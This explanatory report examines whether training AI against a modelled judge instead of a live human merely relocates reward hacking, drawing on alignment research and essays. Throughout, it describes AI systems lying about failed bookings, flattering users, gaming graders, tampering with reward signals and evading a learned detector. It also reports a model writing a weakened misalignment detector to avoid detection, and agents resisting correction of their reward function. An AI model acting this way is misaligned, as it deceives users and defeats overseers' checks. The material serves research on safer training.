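# Does Replacing a Manipulable Human Judge With a Model of One Only Move the Exploit?

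## The live judge and the model that replaces it

Developers commonly train AI systems on human approval. People rate or compare a system's outputs, and training makes the preferred ones more frequent. The method suits tasks such as conversation and summarizing, where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. But it also rewards anything else that raises ratings, such as flattery or false reassurance, which gives the system an incentive to manipulate its raters. One proposed remedy prevents the system from influencing those people and uses a model of a person to judge its outputs instead. The usual objection is that this only moves the problem, because the system will then exploit the model's mistakes.

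Suppose a customer asks a travel company's chat assistant to book a flight to New York, and the booking tool returns an error. The customer sees the chat but not the tool call, and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. If the assistant reports the error, the annoyed customer presses thumbs-down. If it says the booking went through, the customer presses thumbs-up and discovers the truth later. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained assistants in this situation with simulated customers, and the assistants learned to lie. The assistant can also get a thumbs-up by questioning whether New York is a good idea in this weather, or by continuing to ask for travel details as if the failed call had never happened.

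The customer here is a live judge, a real person whose verdict counts and whom the agent can influence. The agent is the AI system that acts and collects the reward. It chooses its outputs by a rule called a policy, usually a neural network. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

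Nothing in that cycle separates a rating the reply deserved from one it obtained in some other way. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) state that an agent has an instrumental goal (a goal it holds only as a means to reward) to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. The customer's belief that the booking went through meets both conditions. Everitt and colleagues draw such situations as diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence. They show that influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward, as a customer who gives the reward does. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, and a customer whom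 no message could sway would occupy the same place in the diagram.

Real customers can be swayed. They may also rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they rarely see everything the agent did. Williams and colleagues add that users are more vulnerable to manipulation than paid annotators, because an agent generally has no information about the annotator who will score it but gets a good deal about a user from their conversation.

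A mild form of the problem has already occurred in commercial training. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after training that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had held this behaviour in check, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. The case involves real users, but the explanation is the company's own and doesn't separate the effects of the different changes.

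### What a modelled judge is made of

A modelled judge is any learned or simulated stand-in for a person's verdict. The best-established kind is the reward model, a network that predicts how people would score an output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. They then show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and fit the reward model to those comparisons. During further training, the reward model scores the language model's outputs, so people judge only a sample.

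The reward model takes the text of a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score r. The modeled probability that a person prefers reply a to reply b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Builders typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. Liu and colleagues reproduce one recorded pair of answers to the question of who the South African president is. One answer is just the name Jacob Zuma. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check recent sources. Because the preferred answer is both correct and more courteous, the reward model cannot learn from this pair alone which quality earned the preference.

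A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Some developers instruct a general-purpose model to act as a user. Others fine-tune a model on messages that real people wrote, training it to predict the next one. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built both kinds, taking the real messages from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Their simulators received the conversation so far and a summary of what the user wanted. The assistant did not receive the summary.

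Most simulators produce only messages, so something else has to score the conversation. In Williams and colleagues' work, however, the simulated customer also supplied the feedback. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message, including a rating from 1 to 5. They restricted the reasoning in these assessments to things a user could notice, so a simulated customer of this kind should have no more information about a failed tool call than a real one. The ratings in their training data came from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which inferred them from the WildChat logs, so the simulators learned to reproduce a model's estimates of what users thought.

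An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts with written instructions to grade outputs in place of a person, so it needs no new human verdicts. The developer decides what goes into the prompt, which can include more information than any customer has. In Suh and colleagues' training runs, two LLM judges received the whole conversation and the user's hidden goal, and each returned a whole number from 0 to 10. A developer could also include the log of tool calls, where the judge could see the booking error. However, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the training target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots.

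The remaining kind is part of the agent's own planning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey models that predict the result of a candidate action, whether a web page, a program's output or a user's reply, from the current state of the interaction. The agent drafts several actions, then predicts and scores the result of each before acting. Developers build the predictor by prompting a language model or by training one on records of states, actions and outcomes. The predictor uses the state visible to the agent, so in the booking case its input can include the failed call.

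A predicted verdict replaces the customer only if it determines the reward. If the customer still gives the reward, the prediction only helps the agent anticipate the live verdict and so secure a favorable one.

### True value, human verdict, model verdict

Three quantities keep the argument straight. Let V be the true value of an output, which for the booking assistant depends on whether the customer has a seat and knows where things stand. Let H be the human verdict, the score that the person gives or would give. Let M be the score that the modelled judge gives. Then, for any output,

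M − V = (M − H) + (H − V).

The first bracket is the modelling error, the gap between the model's verdict and the verdict the person would have given. The second is the inherited error, the gap between the person's verdict and the truth. A perfect model of the person has no modelling error but still has all of the inherited error.

In an invented example scored from 0 to 10, the false report of a successful booking has V = 0, the deceived customer gives it H = 9, and a modelled judge gives it M = 8. The judge copies the customer closely but scores the report 8 points too high, the sum of an inherited error of 9 and a modelling error of −1. A reply that admits the error and then apologizes for four paragraphs has V = 4, H = 3 and M = 8. The judge is 4 points too high here because of modelling error, since the customer would have found the reply tedious. Errors of opposite sign can also mostly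 cancel. A judge that gave the false report a 2 would be a poor copy of the customer but only 2 points too high.

The subtraction assumes that all three numbers share a scale. Reward models do not provide one, because comparisons between replies determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so for these models it is safer to read each letter as the margin by which one reply beats another. H also needs its conditions stated, because a person's verdict depends on what they have seen, how long they had to think, and what the agent has already told them.

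*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same three quantities. Its oracle reward typically comes from experts without a time limit, its human reward from individuals with one, and its training reward from an automatic proxy for the human reward. For programming tasks, the researchers based the proxy on how they saw evaluators check code. The evaluators mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, so the proxy passes any program that passes the two simplest tests available. The proxy's scores correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. Researchers can therefore estimate modelling error and inherited error separately, at least where an answer key exists.

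Both errors vary from one reply to the next, and the agent's policy determines which replies come up, so it matters how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. KL divergence measures this as the average, over replies drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It is 0 when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives a reply that the old policy gave once in a hundred times, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy from drifting far into replies that the reward model scores inaccurately.

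Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimize, and it leaves the network unchanged. The agent draws n replies and keeps the one the judge scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.4 nats for 10 replies, 5.9 for 1,000, and 10 for the 60,000 in the paper's largest run. Enough optimization by either method can lead to overoptimization, where the modelled score keeps rising while true quality falls.

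### Four routes to an undeserved verdict

There are several ways for an agent to seek a better verdict than its work deserves, and calling them all "exploits" tends to blur the differences between them.

It can change the person, as the booking assistant does when it talks the customer out of wanting the trip so that the failed booking no longer matters. Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' emotional state to collect more "likes".

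The assistant can shape the evidence the customer sees. When it falsely reports a successful booking, it gives the customer false information but leaves their standards unchanged. Everitt and colleagues treat this as tampering with the inputs of the reward function, and this report calls it observation tampering. Because a lie also changes a belief, a test is needed to distinguish it from changing the person. A workable test is to tell the customer everything afterwards. A customer who was lied to would take back the thumbs-up, while one who has lost interest in New York might well let it stand.

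The system being judged can search for outputs that the model scores too high, without deceiving the model about the facts or altering its workings. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness and deferential formatting among the usual examples. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and don't count it as tampering. Such outputs can exploit modelling error, as the four-paragraph apology does, or inherited error, as confident bad advice does when the customer would also have liked it.

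Finally, the agent can interfere with the program that runs the reward model, by altering its code, its output or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates and writes one for itself, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. The agent can also alter the training feedback by influencing people, if its outputs win over the annotators whose comparisons will train the next reward model.

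Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking differently, by what the policy exploits: surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment where evaluation takes place. Most hacks in the first three categories would count here as finding inputs that the model misjudges, and the environment category covers both false evidence and interference with the program. Their scheme has no separate category for changing a real person, which is the danger that the modelled judge is meant to address.

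When a model of a judge replaces the live one, which of the four routes (changing the person, shaping the evidence, finding inputs that the model misjudges, interfering with the program) does this remove, and which does it leave open or add?

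## The case that the exploit only moves

Replacing the human judge with a model removes the agent's incentive to change the person. The agent gains nothing by talking a customer out of wanting the trip if the customer's thumbs-up doesn't count. But it can still look for outputs that the model scores too high, and a model that copies people closely may give high scores to the same flattery and bad arguments that win people over.

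Two essays from 2022 make a sweeping version of this objection. Alex Turner, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, wrote the first with Garrett Baker and then restated the argument in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*. Turner and Baker consider a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. The grader can be anything that turns a plan into a score, including a model of a human judge. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they succeed in giving the actor the single aim of finding the plan with the highest estimate. A plan can get a high estimate because it would produce many diamonds or because something about it makes the grader overestimate. The actor aims only for a high estimate, so it has no reason to prefer sound plans to misleading ones.

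An actor can exploit a grader that exists only in its own calculations. In one of Turner's examples, the actor judges a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the actor can't manipulate him directly. But if it can work out what he would conclude, it can also search for plans that he would rate too highly.

### Choosing the highest score selects for errors

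The statistical basis of the argument is the optimizer's curse. Any judge overrates some plans and underrates others. These errors average out if the agent picks a plan at random, but if it picks the highest-scoring of many plans, it will tend to pick one that the judge overrated. The more plans it compares, the larger the overrating tends to be.

Suppose every plan is equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the judge overrates the highest-scoring of 10 plans by about 1.5 points. With 1,000 plans, it overrates the top plan by about 3.2 points, and with a million, by about 4.9.

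Errors this regular do little harm. If the plans' true quality varies about as much as the errors do, half of the winner's lead is real and a wider search still finds better plans. Turner and Baker's conclusion also needs rare, enormous errors. Suppose one plan in a million has an oddity that makes the judge score it 10 million, when good plans score 8 or 9. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. An agent that compares a million has a 63% chance, and one that compares ten million is almost certain to find one. Long plans easily supply that many candidates, since ten possible actions at each step give a million different six-step plans.

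One known remedy is to mark down very high scores, and more severely where the judge is noisier. Turner and Baker reply that this works only if the designers know how noisy the judge is, and that a wide enough search will also find plans for which their estimate of the noise is wrong.

Selection acts on the whole gap between the model's verdict and the truth, so it favors errors copied from the human judge as much as errors made in modelling that judge. Even if the model were a perfect copy, the agent would still search for whatever the person would misjudge.

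### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner and Baker illustrate the argument with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. They imagine that she can give him one of two motives. He can want to do whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well ("evaluation-child"), or he can want to work hard and behave well ("value-child").

At first the two children behave alike, because evaluation-child understands little about his mother and can best earn her approval by studying. As he gets to know her better, he plans by consulting a mental model of her. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans slightly higher when they bring him near that teacher. He studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later, when he is far cleverer than she is, he analyzes her judgment as if it were a computer program and discovers that a certain set of scribbles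 on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, makes the model return a rating of 10 million. An extremely persuasive argument would also work. Meanwhile, value-child has kept working. He knows that his values could drift as he grows up, and he tries to prevent that because he values hard work.

Evaluation-child never has to influence his actual mother. He only needs a plan that his model of her overrates, and such a plan may involve no studying.

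Turner and Baker argue that a simpler goal would not help. They expect a very capable agent to get around a judge of whether it planted flowers or petted dogs just as it would a judge of human values. The designers know what planting a flower is, but the agent is trying to do well on their evaluation of its planting, and that evaluation can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with flowers.

### Attempts to repair the judge

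One natural repair is to make the judge smarter as the agent gets smarter, on the grounds that checking a plan is usually easier than devising one. Turner and Baker answer that this no longer holds when the agent designs its plan to get past the checker, and they doubt that a human-level judge could withstand a human-level agent. Turner gave a probability of about 95% that nobody will train a judge that is secure against an agent of similar ability, and about 90% for a judge somewhat smarter than the agent. These are personal estimates and aren't based on an experiment.

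Another repair is satisficing, or accepting any plan that scores above some threshold. A developer could cap scores at 1, and some good plans would presumably reach the cap. Turner and Baker expect plenty of bad plans to reach it too, and the score would then give the agent no reason to choose a good one. They have a similar doubt about quantilizers, which pick at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, because someone has to supply that range.

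Developers could also penalize suspicious plans, or penalize the agent for thinking about the judge's weaknesses. They would have to read the agent's reasoning to penalize its thoughts, and judging outputs is appealing partly because it doesn't require that. They would need a detector to penalize plans, and the detector would be another judge with its own weaknesses. A detector that caught every misleading plan would have to be about as reliable as the perfect judge the developers lacked.

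Wei Dai, who commented on both essays, proposed a more cautious judge. Turner and Baker had imagined people who think about a plan for 5,000 years before scoring it. Dai said he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his tools, and if he still did not trust himself to look at the plan, he would return an error code instead of a score. Turner replied that the agent would still find an exploit unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. That reply seems too quick, because a judge that can decline only has to recognize when it cannot score a plan reliably, which should be easier than scoring every plan correctly. But the agent could still look for plans that only seem ordinary.

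### Trained by a grade, or aiming at it

Turner and Baker limit their argument to agents that aim at the grade. Training an agent with grades doesn't guarantee that it will aim at them. For example, when a robot touches a diamond and its developer gives it a reward of +1, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computation led to the touch. The robot may end up wanting diamonds, shiny objects, or the reward itself, or it may just tend to go where it went that day.

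An agent can also score its own plans without making a high score its goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score to find a fun day. He would resemble evaluation-child only if he wanted the plan that he would rate as most fun, because then he would be happy with a plan that got a high rating by misleading him about how the day would go.

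Turner's alternative is to build value-child, an agent that cares about the diamonds themselves. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* describes such a child on a school morning, when his friends are talking about the video game Fortnite before class. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream during math and learn less, so he finds an excuse to leave. He never considers how to make himself believe that he worked hard. Turner accepts that value-child can make bad mistakes, such as reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. But value-child does not seek out such mistakes, because a plan that only looks like hard work is no use to him.

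When Dai asked how to produce a value-child, Turner could not say exactly. He pointed out that some people do care about working hard, so such minds are possible, and suggested well-timed praise and M&Ms.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made this argument in the comments on *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*. He argued that any training process uses information from people to shape the agent, and that any such process can go slightly wrong. The mother might end up with a child who values difficult things and enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A developer who rewards an agent for a picture of diamonds, mistaking it for real ones, may end up with an agent that wants pictures. Shah thought both designs carry the same basic risk of strong optimization toward a slightly wrong target, and that Turner had examined this risk in only one of them.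 He also argued that a judge doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors.

Turner answered that the two designs tolerate errors differently. An AI with Shah's present values would probably do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after long reflection, so values can be somewhat wrong without disaster. But if an agent searches for whatever its judge overrates, a single badly overrated plan can be enough to cause disaster. Shah agreed that his own values would be good enough. He worried instead that a developer might reward the wrong thing without noticing, since the agent may then pursue that thing with all its ability.

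Shah's worry applies to modelled judges because a developer training a value-child will probably use one. The judge's errors then matter for the outputs that come up in training, whereas for an agent that aims at the grade, they matter for every plan it considers, including plans it thinks of after becoming much more capable. This is an advantage for Turner's design only if the errors in training are few enough for the right values to form.

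### Helper models as targets

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research organization FAR AI, raises a similar worry based on experimental evidence. Most alignment proposals use helper models, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. FAR AI's researchers knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

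Their most striking example is an opponent they trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games, and its method also worked against other Go programs. The researchers chose Go because they expected it to be a hard case, since Go programs are built to withstand an adversary. Superhuman performance on ordinary inputs therefore does not guarantee good performance on inputs that an adversary chooses. However, a Go program is not a reward model, and this attacker was trained only to beat KataGo.

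According to FAR, the risk to a helper depends on whether the main system has an incentive to exploit it and is able to. When the helper's score is the training signal, exploiting the helper is one way to do well in training, so FAR rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium for systems that learn by imitating human examples, where there is no score to inflate. FAR's researchers acknowledge that these ratings are subjective. The main system's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing power and its access, and the task is easier if it can query the helper or read its code. The researchers also consider having people keep correcting the reward model during training. The main system may then find new errors faster than people can fix them, or it may learn to trick the people, which would bring back the problem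 that the modelled judge was meant to solve.

### Do trained models come to aim at the grade?

Turner told Shah that he did not expect developers to end up with agents that aim at the grade. Recent evidence is less reassuring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tests how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbook passages in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), while another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from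 the first's. A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

They applied this test to several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on, but it stayed small when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The researchers also gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Late in training, the model's honesty depended much more on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded.

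To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

Siding with the grader in a conflict still falls short of caring only about the grade. The researchers also planted the model's beliefs about the grader, and o3's late stages lacked the safety training that a released model receives. Even so, training moved the model toward being an evaluation-child, which nobody had intended.

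A model can also work against the tools that check it. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic asked a model from its study of reward hacking to help write code for the study. The model wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Training on human feedback fixed its behavior in chat but not in programming.

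### Weak search, blind habits and fixed programs

Turner and Baker accept that the optimizer's curse comes in degrees. A researcher who chooses among three projects while in a bad mood may choose badly, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal, and the same goes for an agent that compares only a few plans. Shah replied that we still have to ask where those few plans came from. If training has already shaped the agent's habits against the judge, most of the searching happened during training, over far more than three candidates. And if nothing has selected the plans strongly, he added, the agent probably isn't very capable.

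A policy can also exploit its judge without representing it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that habitually marks difficult software tests as "skip" without reasoning about rewards. Turner and Baker's argument doesn't cover this model, because the model isn't aiming at a grade. It skips the tests because training reinforced whatever scored well. A developer who notices the habit can correct the judge and train again, since the habit exploits only the judge's errors that training happened to find. But if the agent aims at the grade, the same correction may only teach it that the judge has changed.

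The problem also arises without a human judge or a model of one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code the answers to automated tests or hack the tests themselves. Some of them reason explicitly about fooling the grader. A test suite has no feelings to manipulate and wasn't trained to imitate human verdicts, so its flaws are neither human weaknesses nor failures to copy people.

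Some fixed programs are safe from manipulation. In an exchange he published with the second essay, Turner agreed that no agent can fool a rule that gives 1 to one exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. But the designers have to know the sequence beforehand. He expects trouble when the judge has to recognize good real-world plans that the designers could not have written, and such plans are usually why they want a capable agent. Formal mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can confirm a proof that its designers could never have found, and persuasive wording has no effect on the checker.

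One commenter on the first essay questioned how much harm follows when the judge exists only in the agent's planning. The agent might still fool such a judge, the commenter wrote, but this gives it no particular reason to take dangerous actions in the world. Turner replied that judges are easier to fool in open-ended settings, because more can happen and the number of possible plans grows with every step. That explains why the agent would succeed more often, but not why its success would be dangerous. Turner and Baker come closer to explaining the danger in a footnote, where evaluation-child considers building a superhuman AI that would persuade his mother to give the plan top marks. His model of her predicts that she would be convinced, so he builds the AI. This requires a judge that works through a plan's consequences in enough detail to include the AI's arguments, which a reward model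 that scores a finished reply does not do.

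## The case that a modelled judge is safer than a live one

Evaluation-child builds his persuasive AI because he uses his mental model of his mother to predict what she will say after hearing the AI's arguments. He could instead use the model to predict what she thinks today of a plan to build an AI that will talk her into giving top marks. She would presumably be appalled, and the plan would score badly. The case for modelled judges rests on this difference, because a plan's influence on a person can count against it if the plan is scored by that person's present standards.

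### Judging plans by present standards

*Stable Pointers to Value II*, by the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2018), describes an ordinary reinforcement learner, which predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximize it. Such an agent has a reason to take over whatever delivers the reward, which researchers call wireheading. Everitt and colleagues describe a 1954 case in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button for more stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep. Demski considers the reinforcement learner's case the easy problem of wireheading. The agent can avoid it by scoring its plans with the rule it has now, instead of predicting the score it will receive later. A plan to rewrite the rule so that it always returns the maximum then scores badly, because it achieves nothing under the present rule.

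The hard problem arises when the present rule is "how much the person likes the result", because the agent can change the person without changing the rule. Demski's third design, the approval-directed agent, comes from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Such an agent chooses each action by how much the person approves of that action, and does not plan ahead to maximize approval. The person therefore judges a plan to brainwash them before it has affected their judgment.

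The booking assistant has already influenced the customer by the time they rate the chat. A customer it has talked out of a trip to New York may press thumbs-up at the end, but if asked beforehand, the same customer would have said that the assistant shouldn't hide a failed booking this way.

One argument for a modelled judge draws on human pride. Someone who takes pride in being honest because he admires an honest friend will usually not trick that friend into thinking him honest. The trick might well impress the real friend later, but the friend he imagines now is disgusted by it. So a capable mind can work this way, though the example gives no method for training an AI that does.

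### An agent that protects its judge

Everitt and colleagues analyze the solution to the easy problem under the name current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under parameters Θ, which may change over time. From time k onward, an ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future times t, so it can gain by changing the later parameters. A current-RF agent instead maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It scores every predicted state with the parameters at time k, so changing the parameters later does not in itself increase the sum.

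The change may still matter indirectly, as in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A current-RF agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and gathers rocks, because its current reward function gives a low value to a future spent gathering diamonds. Another kind of current-RF agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the other squares, so it ends up gathering diamonds.

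An agent that scores its plans with today's model of a person has no reason to brainwash anyone. But if it foresees the effect of repairing a faulty model, it may have a reason to stop developers from doing so. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it.

The result also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects nothing except the agent's choices. If others can see the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

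A judge that has to keep learning from people needs a further safeguard against manipulation. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that works toward the reward function its users would have arrived at if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The agent gains nothing by steering users' actual corrections, because its goal depends on the corrections they would have made under that policy. However, it may ignore a real correction that they would not have made under that policy.

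### What a learned stand-in lacks

Demski left two problems open for approval-directed agents, and both are still open in 2026. One is whether to trust the learned model of human judgment. A real person can't score plans as the agent considers them, because a useful agent may consider millions, in an internal form that no person can read. The learned model has to score them instead. Wherever the model's judgment differs from the person's, the agent follows the model, and the person can't correct it during planning.

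More examples may not fix a modelled judge. Demski imagines developers who label situations as bridge-building or not, so that a system can learn the concept. The rule "whatever these people labeled as bridge-building in these examples" always fits the labels at least as well as the concept the developers intended. Adding examples can't eliminate it, because people label those too. He suggests asking people about hypothetical cases instead, such as a world where bridges are built and nobody is there to evaluate them. This requires the system to explain its internal concepts in terms people understand, which is also a hard problem.

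The other open problem is competence. A person who judges results can recognize a better battery without knowing its chemistry. A model of that person, used to score plans in advance, has to judge whether an untried electrolyte is worth trying, and the person it copies has no idea. This limits the agent to plans whose value that person could see beforehand. Demski asks how such a system could compete with one that plans ahead freely.

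### Decoupled approval

Christiano's idea can also protect a live judge, if the judge scores each action before the action can affect the judge. In the simplest arrangement, the agent describes an action and a supervisor scores it before the agent acts. A tampering action cannot raise its own score, because the score already exists. However, the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove the wait in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, performs one and asks the supervisor about the other. The performed action may corrupt the supervisor's score. Training uses that score to make the other action more or less likely, and does not use it to adjust the performed action.

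Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which the supervisor would score 1, or to tamper, which the supervisor would score 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the agent asks the supervisor to score the action it performs, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10. If it instead draws the action it asks about separately from the one it performs, half of all questions coincide with tampering, whatever they are about. Questions about working then average 6 and questions about tampering average 5, so working leads by 1 point, as it would if tampering had no effect on scores.

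Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the corruption adds the same amount to the approval of every possible question. The average training update then equals the one uncorrupted approval would have produced, because a bonus shared by all actions favors none of them. They also prove that, in a second version of the method that learns a score for each action in each situation, the differences between the learned scores converge to the true differences in approval.

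The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback passes through a pair of blocks in that world. The distance between the blocks encodes the score, and the agent can push or throw them. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

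| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows show the version of each method that adjusts the policy directly. Most of the improvement came from approval itself. Agents that sought only immediate approval did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they found them on the way to the apples. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks.

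The detector's results are a reason for caution when training against a learned judge. It caught every tampering episode by a standard agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off.

The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so its approval was accurate by design. A real supervisor can make mistakes. If the assistant asks, "Shall I tell the customer that everything is in order?", a supervisor who doesn't know that the booking failed will say yes. Training then reinforces the lie without any tampering or corruption of the score. Decoupling may make such mistakes more common, because the supervisor has to judge an action that nobody performed and whose effects nobody saw.

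The proof also fails when tampering raises the score of tampering specifically. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. For example, an assistant that persuades a supervisor that white lies are kind gains points only for lying. In the example above, suppose the 10 extra points go only to questions about tampering. If the agent tampers with probability p, those questions average 10p, while questions about working still average 1. Working scores higher only while p is below 0.1. The researchers suspect that their guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at each step, but they have not proved it.

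### Leaving people's preferences out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat decoupled approval, current-RF optimization and a frozen model of someone's preferences as versions of one idea. Some parts of the world, such as political beliefs, are delicate, meaning that designers can't easily specify a reward for them and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. Designers can calculate the agent's reward as if its actions had no effect on those beliefs, instead of trying to reward the right ones.

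They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still standing there. Pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way, and the designers don't have to add a penalty for pushing. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to the person's real position but has no reason to change it.

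To apply the method, designers must estimate what the delicate thing, such as a person's preferences, would have been without the agent's influence. They can simulate a trusted policy, forecast how people normally change, or assume that nothing changes. The last option amounts to using a frozen model of the person's preferences as the judge.

Removing the incentive to influence people does not guarantee that they stay unaffected. The three researchers tested their objective on a simulated recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. The objective reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but it did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The researchers conclude that the method is safe only where accidental influence does little harm, and they expect that condition to be hard to prove.

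Side effects therefore need measuring too, and a model of people can help with that. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a network on records of what a recommender had shown its users and what they had chosen. The network learned to estimate each user's preferences and to predict how they would change under a recommender not yet deployed. The researchers then trained a new recommender with a penalty for moving users away from both their initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

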